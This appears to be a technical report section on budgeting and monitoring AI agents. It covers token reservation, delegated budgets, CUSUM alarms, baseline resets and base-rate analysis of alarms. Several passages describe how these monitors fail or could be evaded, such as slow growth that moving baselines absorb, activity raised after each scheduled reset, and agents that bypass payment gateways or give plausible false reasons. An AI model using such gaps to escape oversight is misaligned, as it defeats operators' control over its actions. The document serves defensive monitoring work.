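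A budget can cover several resources at once. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) uses a budget that covers six, and gives the following example.

| | Iterations | Calls | Tokens | Seconds | Retries | Handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 30 | 100 | 500,000 | 300 | 5 | 3 |
| Subagent 1 | 15 | 50 | 100,000 | 120 | 2 | 1 |
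| Subagent 2 | 10 | 35 | 50,000 | 60 | 2 | 1 |
| Subagent 3 | 5 | 15 | 10,000 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| Subagents' total | **30** | **100** | 160,000 | 210 | **5** | 2 |

The total is within the parent's budget for every resource, so the subagents may start. But the parent's own activity also counts against that budget, and this division leaves it 340,000 tokens but no iterations or calls.

Their software checks the sums before any model call, so it can reject an impossible plan before using any of the budget. Each check adds only 0.65 microseconds. Talluri and colleagues also prove that total use stays within the parent's budget if every tool call uses a fixed, known amount. That condition is unrealistic for tokens, because nobody knows the length of a model's reply in advance. If the amounts vary, the proof covers only the expected total. They have so far tested the system on a stand-in for real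 software tasks.

Ye and Tan tested delegated budgets on 50 research topics. A parent divided at most 100,000 tokens among three agents, one to research the topic, one to analyse the findings and one to write a report. The researcher could also make at most six web searches. In all 50 trials, the agents' allocations never added up to more than the parent had. But in one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it.

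### Counting after a call or reserving before it

The agent overshot its budget by 40% because the monitor counted tokens after each call returned, which is when a model's token use is first known. Such a monitor can block the next call but not the one that exceeds the budget.

The last call before a halt is usually one of the largest, because it rereads the longest history. If an agent's first three calls read 10,000, 12,000 and 14,000 tokens, as in the earlier example, it has used 36,000 of its 40,000 tokens, so the monitor allows a fourth call. That call reads 16,000 and brings the total to 52,000, an overshoot close to the one Ye and Tan observed.

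Parallel calls make this worse. If ten subagents share a budget with 4,000 tokens left, all ten can pass the budget check before any of them finishes. If each then makes a 16,000-token call, together they exceed the budget by 156,000 tokens.

The alternative is to reserve the maximum number of tokens a call could use before it starts. The software can measure the length of the input and cap the length of the reply. If the budget can't cover the sum of the two, the software blocks the call. Otherwise, it reserves that amount and returns any unused tokens to the budget after the call. In the example, this would block the fourth call at 36,000 tokens. Reservation keeps the total within the budget as long as the maximum is accurate, but it can stop a run that would have finished. If the reply cap is 8,000 tokens and most replies use 500, the software will block some calls that the budget could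 have covered.

Careless code can undermine either method by copying a budget, so that two subagents each spend the same 10,000 tokens. *Token Budgets* (2026), which also catalogues 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets, addresses this with a library for the programming language Rust. A program that uses the library won't compile if it copies a budget or uses one after delegating it. In a comparison at one tight cap, the library performed no better than an ordinary counter or Ye and Tan's system, but the test did not include the programming mistakes that the library prevents.

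### Lost replies and late payments

Reservations can still let agents exceed their shared limit when a reply gets lost. Suppose a parent may authorise two payments and assigns one each to subagents A and B. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request but receives no reply, so after a timeout the parent assumes A has failed and reassigns A's payment to B. B pays again, and then A's original request goes through. The agents have made three payments with authority for two, even though each allocation seemed correct at the time.

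This example comes from *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026). Zhu and Wang point out that a longer timeout would not solve the problem, because the parent cannot tell a request that never arrived from one whose reply is late. Their system therefore keeps the amount reserved until the receiving service confirms the payment or proves that it can no longer happen, which means the money stays locked if the service never answers.

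The researchers tested a prototype by killing its processes at awkward moments, such as just after a payment but before the reply. It stayed within budget in all ten test cases. An independent checker also caught the overspending in a version they had deliberately weakened to give refunds after a timeout. The prototype did not transfer budgets between separate databases. The guarantee also requires a gateway that handles every payment, recognises repeated requests and can report what happened to them. An agent with its own payment credentials could bypass the gateway.

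Zhu and Wang also prove that if two agents can't communicate and both are free to spend the last unit of a shared budget, they may overspend it. To prevent this, an operator has to assign that unit to one of them beforehand or make both wait. Even a perfectly enforced budget can't stop a compromised agent from wasting its own share, which is one reason Zhu and Wang still recommend rate limits and a cap on how deeply agents can delegate.

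### Stopping early on a forecast

An ordinary budget stops a run only after the run has used it up. If a forecast shows earlier that the run won't finish within its budget, the operator can stop it and save the remaining tokens. *TokenCast* tested this by replaying 288 recorded runs of GPT-5.4 on 144 software problems, under seven budgets from 174,000 to 604,000 tokens. The controller updated its forecast after each call and stopped the run if the predicted total exceeded the budget.

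On average, the controller used 21.3% fewer tokens than a fixed budget while the same share of runs reached their recorded end. The table gives the results for the tightest, middle and loosest budgets.

| Budget | Runs that reached their end | Tokens per run, fixed budget | Tokens per run, with forecasts | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 174,000 | 30.2% | 154,700 | 101,100 | **34.6%** |
| 277,000 | 59.7% | 210,400 | 165,000 | 21.6% |
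| 604,000 | 89.9% | 280,700 | 258,800 | 7.8% |

These totals imply that, under the tightest budget, the controller stopped unfinished runs after about 97,000 tokens on average instead of 174,000.

The runs counted as reaching their recorded end include some that failed to solve the problem. The budgets were also much tighter than a safety limit would normally be. Even the loosest stopped a tenth of the runs, whereas the limits calculated above stop at most 1.3% of legitimate runs. Because the saving shrinks as the budget grows, a forecast would probably save little on ordinary runs under a safety limit. It could save more on a runaway, but the replay did not measure that.

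The method also needs a forecast that is accurate and takes few tokens to make. With one rival forecast, the controller saved 81.3% of tokens under the tightest budget, but it stopped so many runs early that only 13.5% reached their end. When the controller used the agent's own forecasts, total token use was 4.7% to 75.6% higher than with a fixed budget, because the forecasts themselves used so many tokens.

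### What happens at the limit

Delaying the next call is the mildest response and suits rate limits. A legitimate run finishes late, while a loop continues more slowly.

Refusing the call limits the damage, but the agent may try again. In the GitHub case, the agent retried twice before it reported the error to its user. The error message should therefore state which limit the agent has reached and whether and when it can continue. A refusal can also leave work half done, such as a migration that has moved 6,000 of 10,000 records. An agent that changes data needs a warning early enough to reach a safe stopping point, perhaps at 80% of its budget, an example figure from Ye and Tan. Ye and Tan also note that models often exceed a tight budget even when told about it, so the software around the agent still has to enforce the limit.

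A third option is to narrow the agent's permissions. An agent that can't write data or contact new hosts can still report what it found but can do less harm. This is a good response to suspected manipulation, but it is less useful when an agent is reading too much or spending heavily on model calls.

The monitor can also ask the agent for a reason, which takes seconds and may produce a claim the monitor can check. If the agent replies that the ticket covers 400 orders, the monitor can count them. A reason that nobody can check is weak evidence, because a manipulated agent may give one that sounds just as plausible.

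Pausing the run until a person approves it is usually the most reliable response, but it is slow. At 1,000 runs a day and a limit of 190 calls, about 13 legitimate runs a day would wait for approval, and those paused overnight might wait until morning.

The best limit also depends on the response, because a milder response reduces c. In the example with $5 calls, lowering c from $20 to $2 moves the best limit from about 190 calls to about 100, where it affects around 10% of legitimate runs. An operator could therefore ask for a reason at 100 calls and pause the run at 190. The limit of 100 is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes that the response ends a runaway, and asking for a reason often won't.

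### What platforms and security guidance provide

Model providers offer spending limits, but some of their controls only send a warning. Guildwise HQ's *Provider spend caps as the last brake for an AI agent team* (2026) explains that OpenAI's spend alerts notify the team but do not stop requests. The operator has to turn on a separate hard limit to make requests fail once tracked spending reaches it. Anthropic lets an organisation set a monthly cap and further limits for individual workspaces. At the limit, requests fail with HTTP error 400 and a message stating when access will resume. Client software usually retries after error 429, the usual code for too many requests, but not after 400, which it treats as a faulty request.

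Monthly caps are too coarse to replace a budget for each run. If ten agents share a workspace with a $5,000 cap, one runaway agent could spend the whole amount on the first night of the month and leave the other nine without model access.

On Microsoft's Azure cloud, an operator can cap tokens at the gateway through which agents reach the model. Bertram (2026), in *5 Ways to Stop Azure AI Agents from Blowing Your Budget*, recommends also capping steps and retries in the agent's own code and giving each tool a circuit breaker, which cuts the tool off when it keeps failing. Such a breaker might have stopped the accounting agent early, if its trouble did begin with a failing tool.

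OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, has released a Top 10 for agentic applications. Zuplo's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* lists the categories, which include goal hijacking, tool misuse and abuse of an agent's identity or privileges. Zuplo argues that a gateway can mitigate at least half of the risks, though it has a commercial interest in saying so. The categories can help an operator decide which tools to limit first, but the operator has to work out the numerical limits from the agent's own runs and costs.

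Agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents, provide some of the limits an operator needs. Ye and Tan compared eight frameworks and found that all could cap the number of iterations and the running time, and nearly all fully supported token limits. None had a rule for dividing a budget between a parent agent and its subagents, so an operator whose agents delegate work would have to add one.

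## Telling a sudden jump from growth in legitimate work

Forecasts and limits go out of date as an agent's work changes. When activity rises well above its recent level (a scale jump), the agent may have more or larger authorised tasks (workload growth). It may also be doing more than its tasks require. Total activity alone doesn't distinguish these causes, but a monitor can split the total into parts that have different explanations.

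### Splitting a rise into its parts

The data an agent accesses in a day is the product of three numbers:

data accessed = tasks × calls per task × data per call

In a hypothetical case, an agent's tool calls rise from 10,000 to 60,000 a day. It used to handle 500 tasks a day at 20 calls each and now handles 1,500 at 40 calls each.

Subtraction can't fully separate the effect of more tasks from the effect of more calls per task. Of the 50,000 extra calls, 20,000 come from 1,000 new tasks at the old 20 calls each, and 10,000 come from 20 extra calls on each of the old 500 tasks. The other 20,000 are extra calls on new tasks, so they belong to both causes. Logarithms avoid this overlap because the logarithm of a product is the sum of its factors' logarithms.

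| | Before | After | Multiple | Natural logarithm | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks a day | 500 | 1,500 | 3 | 1.10 | **61%** |
| Calls per task | 20 | 40 | 2 | 0.69 | **39%** |
| Records per call | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Records a day | 50,000 | 300,000 | 6 | 1.79 | 100% |

On this scale, a larger number of authorised requests can explain the 61% of the rise that comes from more tasks, but not the 39% that comes from more activity per task. These percentages are shares of the growth, not of the calls. At 20 calls each, 1,500 tasks would need 30,000 calls, so half of the day's 60,000 calls still need an explanation.

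If the average result had also grown from 5 records to 20, the agent would be reading 24 times as many records a day. The largest share of that rise, 44%, would come from the increase in data per call, which a count of calls would not show.

A change in the mix of tasks can make the split misleading. Suppose a lookup takes 10 calls and a fault investigation takes 60. If the workload grows from 400 lookups and 100 investigations to 600 lookups and 900 investigations, the total rises from 10,000 calls to 60,000. The average doubles from 20 calls per task to 40, even though each kind of task takes the same number of calls as before. The monitor should therefore do the calculation separately for each kind of task.

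The number of tasks also has to come from a record that the agent can't write to. If an agent can open its own tickets, work that nobody requested will look like growth in demand.

### Detecting a lasting rise

One day at 40 calls per task could be chance, but a week of such days probably isn't. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a method for adding up evidence over time. Each day, the monitor calculates x, the natural logarithm of that day's calls per task divided by the baseline, and updates a running sum:

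S = max(0, S + x − k)

It raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. On a normal day x is close to 0, so subtracting the allowance k lowers S. Because S can't fall below 0, a long quiet period doesn't build up a negative total that could hide a later rise.

With k = 0.2 and h = 1, a doubling gives x = 0.69 and adds 0.49 to S each day. S reaches 0.49, 0.99 and then 1.48, which exceeds h and triggers an alarm on day 3. A lasting 20% rise gives x = 0.18, which is less than k, so S stays at 0. The table gives the alarm day for steady rises of several sizes, ignoring random variation.

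| Calls per task, compared with the baseline | Alarm with h = 1 | Alarm with h = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% higher | Never | Never |
| 30% higher | Day 17 | Day 33 |
| 50% higher | Day 5 | Day 10 |
| Double | **Day 3** | Day 5 |
| Triple | Day 2 | Day 3 |
| Four times | Day 1 | Day 2 |

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) compares CUSUM with the Shewhart chart, an older method that checks only the latest value. The chart gives the best chance of catching a change the moment it happens, but one set to alarm at three times the baseline would never detect a lasting doubling. The two methods work well together because the chart catches big jumps and CUSUM catches smaller rises that persist.

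A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but slows detection. In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, the average of a random series shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, too little to see on a graph. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detects the shift 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would detect it sooner, but it sets off a false alarm at observation 112, well before the shift.

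The exchange is better than it sounds. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives a lower limit on the average time to a false alarm, which is e to the power of the threshold. This applies when each day's score is a log-likelihood ratio, meaning the logarithm of how much more probable the day's value is after the change than before it. If x varies normally around 0 with variance σ², and the change to be detected is a rise of 2k, the ratio is

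(2k/σ²) × (x − k)

This is the monitor's own daily score multiplied by a constant, so the average time to a false alarm is at least

e^(2kh/σ²) days

If calls per run follow the earlier lognormal distribution with a log standard deviation of 1, the variance of x is roughly 1.72 divided by the number of tasks a day. With k = 0.2, h = 1 and 20 tasks a day, false alarms come at least 105 days apart on average. Raising h to 2 extends this minimum to about 30 years and delays detection of a doubling by only two days. With 10 tasks a day and h = 1, the minimum is 10 days. The formula assumes that days are independent, and its other approximations are least accurate when there are few tasks, so the operator should also test the settings on past data.

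A daily sum is too slow to catch an agent whose usage gets out of control quickly. The accounting agent with the $50,000 bill did its damage within an hour, and only a limit would have stopped it. The monitor can update the sum hourly instead, but each hour contains fewer tasks, so the sum varies more by chance.

### Baselines that follow the calendar

Activity also varies with the time of day, the day of the week and the day of the month. A seasonal baseline compares Monday morning with past Monday mornings, and the end of the month with past month-ends.

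The right baseline for an agent's activity depends on what starts its work. Crawlers, which collect pages in bulk, produce fairly constant traffic over 24 hours, according to *AI Traffic Growth*, a report by the web content delivery company Fastly. Traffic from fetchers, which retrieve pages for users of AI assistants, follows a pattern closer to human activity. An agent that answers users' questions therefore needs a baseline for each part of the day, while a single baseline may be enough for an agent that works on a schedule.

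Finer baselines need more history. There are 168 hours in a week, so four weeks of data provide only four examples of each hour. One way to reduce the data needed is to use a seasonal baseline for the number of tasks and a plain one for calls per task, which probably varies less from hour to hour.

### Flash crowds and attacks on websites

Website operators faced a similar problem a generation ago. A flash crowd is a surge of legitimate visitors, for example after a major news event. A denial-of-service attack is an attempt to keep legitimate users off a site, often by flooding it with requests. Both can overload a server, but the operator wants to serve the crowd and block the attack.

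In *Flash Crowds and Denial of Service Attacks*, Jung, Krishnamurthy and Rabinovich (2002) looked for features that distinguish surges of legitimate traffic from attacks. They studied flash crowds in the logs of two websites. One let viewers play along with a television show and received 13.0 million requests in a day, 71% of them within 100 minutes. The other published results of Chile's 1999 presidential election and received 88% of its 2.6 million requests in under five hours. For attacks, they used logs of password guessing at two sites and of the Code Red worm at five servers.

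Traffic volume did not distinguish the crowds from the attacks. The speed of the rise also helped little, because traffic to the television site grew over about 15 minutes, while traffic to the election site reached half its peak in about 40 seconds.

The sources of the requests were more informative. Jung and colleagues grouped visitors' addresses into clusters, each covering one part of the internet. Of the clusters active during the flash crowds, 42.7% in the television event and 82.9% in the election event had visited the site before the surge. In the four Code Red logs where they could make the comparison, the figures were 0%, 0.6%, 1.8% and 14.3%. They needed the clusters because few individual visitors had appeared before in either kind of event.

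In the flash crowds, requests per visitor fell because the server slowed down and people had to wait for pages. The worm kept sending requests at a fixed rate however the server performed, and a password guesser typically sent 600 to 1,000 requests a minute from one address. Legitimate visitors spread their requests over many pages, though they favoured the popular ones, while attackers mostly requested between one and three files.

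Jung and colleagues' slides on the same work describe a procedure based on these differences. The server records which clusters visit in quiet periods. When its performance degrades past a threshold, it drops requests from unfamiliar clusters and from visitors whose request rate is far from average, except for proxies, which carry the traffic of many people. This is unfair to legitimate visitors from small networks, but an overloaded server has to drop some requests anyway.

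The evidence is limited to two flash crowds and seven logs of attacks in which the attackers did not try to blend in. As late as 2011, *Going Viral* (Wendell and Freedman) described the published record of flash crowds as a few anecdotal examples. The next table shows how well each feature applies to agents.

| Feature | Flash crowd | Attack | Use for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar sources | Many | Few | Good, if the source is the person or system that assigned the task |
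| Rate per visitor | Lower than usual | Fixed or very high | Good, as calls per task |
| Response to a slow server | Requests slow down | No change | Poor, because legitimate agents also retry |
| Spread of requests | Many pages | One to three files | Partial, because a loop is narrow but a sweep is wide |

Network addresses are no longer much use for telling a sudden jump from legitimate growth. Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026) reports that 99.3% of sampled requests from Muse, Meta's personal agent, came from cloud and content-delivery infrastructure. Agents working for thousands of people may therefore appear to come from the same few networks, so the monitor needs data on who assigned the work.

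### Five checks, in order

When an alarm goes off, a monitor can look for an explanation in five places, starting with the easiest to check. The first three require only counts and a change log, while the last two require some knowledge of what the agent did.

| Check | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Have authorised requests risen to match? | How much of the rise comes from more tasks | Why each task takes more calls |
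| 2. Is there a new model, prompt or tool version? | A likely cause, if the dates match | Whether the new behaviour is acceptable |
| 3. Have similar agents risen too? | A shared cause, such as an outage | Whether that cause is harmless |
| 4. Is output per action steady? | Whether the extra calls get work done | Whether anyone wanted that work |
| 5. Has the agent touched new kinds of resource? | A change in what the agent is doing | Misuse of familiar resources |

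Each check may explain only part of the rise, so the monitor should subtract that part and apply the remaining checks to what is left. In the opening example, a matching rise in requests explains the threefold increase in tasks but not the doubling of calls per task, which the other checks should examine. If there is any sign of serious harm, such as a destructive command or an unknown outside host, the monitor should stop the agent before running the checks.

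Switching to a new model can change call counts. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) measured how agents use tools over long series of tasks. Four of the models made between 13.07 and 13.81 calls per task to their working environment. But GPT-5.4 looked up its own past records 0.14 times per task, compared with 6.41 times for GPT-5.5. Excluding calls that manage memory and skills, an operator who switched from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 would see calls per task rise by 40% to 53%. The CUSUM above would raise an alarm between the fifth and eighth day, although the work had not changed.

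The version check can also give false reassurance, because an attacker who tampers with a tool may deliver the change as an update. A matching date explains when the rise began, but it doesn't show that the update was safe.

For the third check, "similar" agents should be those that share a model, tool or data source with the one under review. If activity has risen only among agents that use a particular database, that database is the first thing to investigate. A rise in one agent alone suggests that the cause is its own tasks or something it has read. A shared rise can still be harmful, as it was in the Hugging Face attack.

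Output per action is the number of finished items divided by the number of calls. It falls when an agent is stuck. More calls do not always produce better work. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), different models made between 19 and 174 tool calls to answer one question about Virginia law on equipment leases, and the five with a full score all made between 37 and 45. Kimi K2.6 made 174 calls. Its answer met every content criterion but cited no legal authority, so it failed the check on its sources. A monitor that counted every finished answer would have included this one, so the count should include only work that passes a quality check.

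AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends monitoring such quality scores alongside activity, since a sudden drop can reveal a problem before the activity alarms go off. It also suggests measures suited to each type of agent, such as outgoing emails and retrievals across customers for customer support, or queries and joins between tables for data analysis. These make the fifth check easier, because a support agent that starts reading many customers' records stands out even if its total activity is ordinary.

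An agent's use of new resources is, on its own, weak evidence of overreach. In the flash crowds, 61% of the television site's documents and 82% of the election site's were accessed only during the surge. New work often requires new material, so the test is whether the declared task accounts for it.

### The checks on three hard cases

The first hypothetical case is a data migration. An agent normally handles 100 tasks a day at 20 calls each. It then receives a ticket to copy 40,000 customer records to a new system, at one call per record. Its daily calls rise from 2,000 to 42,000 and its average calls per task from 20 to about 416, so CUSUM raises an alarm on the first day.

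The size stated in the ticket explains nearly all of the jump, although one more ticket raises the number of requests by only 1%. The agent copies one record per call, and the only new resource it uses is the system named in the ticket, so this is workload growth. But an agent stealing the same records could produce almost the same volume, so the monitor must also compare the data's destination with the ticket.

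In the second case, a database goes down for part of the day and causes a retry storm, in which agents keep repeating requests that fail. An agent receives its usual 500 tasks, but its calls per task triple. The daily CUSUM reaches only 0.90 and falls to 0.70 the next day, so it never raises an alarm. An hourly CUSUM would be more likely to detect the storm.

Failures of this kind are common. Daniel Vaughan's *87% Agent, 13% Human* (2026) summarises a study of 13.5 million sessions with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Something failed in 9% of turns, and the resulting loops averaged 36 model calls. The median for an entire session was 15 calls, according to Vaughan's *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (2026). Retry loops can also be slow. At the 95th percentile of duration, failed commands took 48 times as long as successful ones, so an agent's hourly pace could drop while it was stuck.

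The third check is the most useful here because activity rises at the same time in every agent that depends on the database. Output per action falls sharply, which rules out workload growth. The operator should pause the retries until the database recovers. The fifth check still matters because Yang and colleagues found that errors can lead agents towards tools with wider authority. Once the database is back, the agent may have a backlog to clear, so a rise in finished tasks the next day would be legitimate.

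In the third case, the operator expected an audit to find 200 discrepancies, but it found 20,000. At 3 calls per discrepancy, the agent needs 60,000 calls instead of 600. Nobody has made a new request, no version has changed, and similar agents show no such jump. All three could also be true if the agent were pursuing a goal of its own.

The agent still resolves one discrepancy every 3 calls and reads the same ledgers as before, which points towards a legitimate cause. But the agent itself produced the list of discrepancies, and all 20,000 could be false if the two ledgers record dates in different time zones. Its output per action would look just as steady in that case. Someone should examine a sample of the discrepancies, and a person with authority should then confirm the larger job.

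| Check | Migration | Retry storm | Larger audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised requests | One ticket naming 40,000 records | No rise | No rise |
| Versions | No change | No change | No change |
| Similar agents | No rise | **Same rise** | No rise |
| Output per call | Steady | **Collapses** | Steady |
| New resources | The system named in the ticket | None, unless the agent looks for a way round | None |
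| Likely explanation | Workload growth | Fault | Workload growth, if a person confirms it |

### Evidence that legitimate runs are lengthening

Some of the rise in monitored activity is real growth in what people ask agents to do. The best direct evidence of this growth is limited to the longest runs. Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was fairly stable. A limit set at the 95th percentile would therefore have needed little adjustment, while one at the 99.9th would soon have been out of date.

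The increase was smooth and did not jump when new models came out. Anthropic suggests that experienced users were learning to trust the agent with larger jobs and that the product was improving. Among its own staff, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. But the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. By mid-February the number of users had doubled, and people back from holiday may have brought more tightly defined work. Growth of this kind can reverse, and limits extrapolated from the autumn trend would have been too high.

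These figures measure minutes, and a faster model can make more calls in less time. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) counts actions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each prompt led to about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. The report gives no trend for actions per prompt, but the kind of work changed over the period. Fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19%, while writing and data analysis together doubled to about 20%. The estimated market value of the average session rose by 27%.

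The users matter as well. A prompt from a novice typically led to about 5 actions and one from an expert to 12. If a team's novices become experts, its calls per prompt could more than double without any change in the agent. (The gap shrinks when the comparison controls for the kind of work and other factors.)

In *TraceLab*'s records from 43 developers, the median request took 2 tool calls, the average was 10.8, and the top 1% of requests took at least 113. The records run from September 2025 to June 2026, but the analysis reports no trend over those months, so it isn't evidence of growth. When requests vary this much, a few more very long ones can raise the average noticeably while the typical request stays the same, so a monitor should track the median and an upper percentile separately.

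Other evidence is less direct. Daniel Vaughan's *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) summarises a study by OpenAI and Duke University in which Codex users delegated tasks lasting several hours and ran agents side by side. Help Net Security reports that AI agent traffic on the network of DataDome, a bot-detection company, grew by 41.5% in the third quarter of 2026, which left policies based on the previous quarter's averages out of date. This was growth in total requests, so it could have come entirely from more agents and more users.

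A METR time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person, not by how long the model runs. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) estimated that horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024. METR had estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, whereas only one turn in a thousand in Claude Code lasted more than about 42 minutes. Both figures can be right because a model may finish five hours of human work in far less time and with few calls. Time horizons suggest that people will be able to delegate larger tasks, but an operator can't use them to forecast how many actions an agent will take.

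### When to reset a baseline

A baseline has to change when the agent or its work changes permanently, usually because of a new model, a rewritten prompt, a new tool or a new kind of authorised task. A monitor could instead recalculate its baseline continuously from recent weeks of activity. AWS recommends baselines that adapt to normal variation because they raise fewer false alarms than fixed thresholds. But they can also adapt to a problem that grows slowly enough.

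Suppose an agent's calls per task rise by 1% a day. Against a fixed baseline, the CUSUM with k = 0.2 and h = 1 raises an alarm on day 34, when calls per task are 40% above normal. If the baseline is instead the average of the previous 28 days, it lags the rise by about two weeks, so the logarithm x levels off at 0.14, below k, and the CUSUM never raises an alarm. After a year, the agent makes 38 times as many calls per task as it did at the start. The same moving baseline would still catch a sudden doubling on day 3, so testing only with sudden jumps would not reveal the weakness.

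Resetting by hand can fail in a similar way. A lasting 20% rise doesn't trigger this CUSUM. If the operator reset the baseline every month and calls per task rose by 20% each time, calls per task would be 8.9 times as high after a year without triggering it. An attacker who knew the schedule could increase an agent's activity by 20% after each reset.

The monitor should therefore keep two baselines. The first follows recent activity and lets the monitor detect sudden jumps. The second is the activity level in the last set of runs that a person audited, and it should change only after a new audit. The monitor raises an alarm when activity reaches, say, twice the second baseline, however slowly it got there.

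It also helps to give the agent the same small set of reference tasks every week in a test copy of its systems. Demand can't affect the number of calls these tasks take. If the agent starts using more calls on them, its model, prompt or tools have probably changed. If calls per task rise only in live work, the cause is more likely to be the live tasks or something the agent encounters while doing them.

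An operator shouldn't reset the baseline on the first day after a change. In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, tool rounds per task (turns in which the agent made at least one call) rose from 10.72 to 12.70 when the agents' environment changed, then fell to 11.21 by the fourth affected task. A baseline from the first affected task alone would have been about 13% too high. The new baseline also needs enough runs. With the skewed distribution used above, it takes about 700 runs to bring the standard error of the average down to 5%. Until then, the operator can keep the old budgets, investigate runs that exceed them, and leave any still under investigation out of the new baseline.

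## How much an alarm about volume proves

A well-maintained baseline makes alarms about volume more accurate, but most of them may still be false. Because agents rarely diverge from their tasks, even a small false alarm rate on ordinary runs can produce far more false alarms than real ones.

### Rare divergence and frequent false alarms

Suppose an operator's agents complete 100,000 runs, and in 10 of them the agent does something nobody asked for. A detector flags 9 of those 10. If its false alarm rate is 1%, it also flags about 1,000 of the other 99,990 runs, so only 9 of its roughly 1,009 alarms are correct.

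| False alarm rate | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 9 | **0.9%** |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9 | **47%** |
| 0.001% | 1 | 9 | 90% |

Even if the detector caught all 10 divergent runs at a false alarm rate of 1%, the share of alarms that are correct would rise only from 0.89% to 0.99%.

In 1999, Stefan Axelsson wrote about the base-rate fallacy in intrusion detection, the search for attackers in the records of computer systems. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare the event is. Axelsson argued that intrusions make up such a small share of recorded events that a detector's usefulness depends mainly on how well it avoids false alarms.

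A threshold on volume alone can't easily reach a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. With the skewed distribution used earlier (a log standard deviation of 1), the threshold would have to be 41 times the volume of the median run. Many divergent runs would stay below that, so the detection rate would probably fall well under 90%.

An alarm that is right less than 1% of the time can still be worth checking. If each check takes $20 of staff time, 1,009 checks cost about $20,000. Stopping one run like the accounting agent's $50,000 loop early enough would save more than that. But people who see 111 false alarms for every real one may stop checking carefully.

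The base rate also depends on what the operator is looking for. Suppose the operator is looking for loops and other waste, which occur in 5% of runs. With the same detection and false alarm rates, the detector would flag 4,500 wasteful runs and 950 sound ones, so 83% of alarms would be right. The 5% is invented, but it is well within the range that Do and colleagues obtained from their judge for resource exhaustion in coding agents. An alarm about volume can therefore be good evidence of waste even when it is poor evidence that someone has manipulated the agent.

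### The strength of an alarm

The likelihood ratio measures how much an alarm should change the operator's mind:

likelihood ratio = detection rate / false alarm rate

For a detector that flags 90% of divergent runs and 1% of sound ones, the ratio is 90. A ratio of 1 would mean that the alarm is no evidence at all. To find the probability that an alarm is right, we multiply the odds before the alarm by the ratio:

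odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

In the example, the odds before the alarm are 10 to 99,990, or about 1 to 10,000, and after it they are 90 to 10,000, or about 1 to 111. This form separates the detector from the workload, so an operator whose agents diverge ten times as often can keep the ratio of 90 and change only the starting odds.

A bare alarm also omits the size of the excess. The next table groups the same invented runs by their scale ratio, R.

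| Scale ratio | Divergent runs | Sound runs | Likelihood ratio | Share that are divergent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less (no alarm) | 1 | 98,990 | 0.1 | 0.001% |
| Between 1 and 3 | 2 | 900 | 22 | 0.2% |
| Between 3 and 10 | 3 | 90 | 333 | 3% |
| Above 10 | 4 | 10 | **4,000** | **29%** |

The last three rows contain the 9 real alarms and 1,000 false ones from the first example. A run in the last row is over 100 times as likely to be divergent as one in the second row, but a monitor that reported only "alarm" would not distinguish between them. Monitors should therefore report the scale ratio itself.

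Few operators have seen enough divergent runs to fill in the second column of this table with real data. They can stage such runs in a test copy of their systems, but the resulting ratios apply only to the kinds of divergence they thought to stage.

### Adding a second signal

A second signal multiplies the odds again if it is independent of the first. Suppose 60% of divergent runs contact an outside host that the task doesn't account for, and 0.5% of sound runs do. This signal has a likelihood ratio of 120, so the two signals together have a ratio of 90 × 120 = 10,800, which turns odds of 1 to 10,000 into slightly better than even.

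Of the 9 divergent runs with a volume alarm, about 5.4 also contact an unexplained host. Of the 1,000 sound runs with a volume alarm, about 5 do. So 52% of the runs with both signals are divergent, compared with 0.9% of all runs with a volume alarm. But a monitor that requires both signals catches only 5.4 of the 10 divergent runs on average, while the volume alarm alone catches 9.

The absence of an unexplained host lowers the chance that a run with a volume alarm is divergent to 0.36%.

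All of this assumes that the two signals are independent, meaning that large sound runs are no more likely than other sound runs to show the second signal. That is often false, because large legitimate tasks tend to involve more hosts, more files and more errors. If 10% of the flagged sound runs contact an unexplained host, instead of 0.5%, the second check leaves about 100 false alarms, and only 5% of the remaining alarms are right.

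An operator can avoid this mistake by measuring the second signal's false alarm rate on sound runs that have already set off the first alarm. Token counts and call counts are a poor pair of signals, because a run with many calls almost always uses many tokens. A change of direction after the agent reads an outside page is probably a better signal to combine with volume, since it doesn't follow from the size of the task.

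### Harmful runs of ordinary size

In many attacks, divergent runs are not large, although the examples so far are based on the assumption that they usually are. A volume alarm misses any activity that stays within normal volume.

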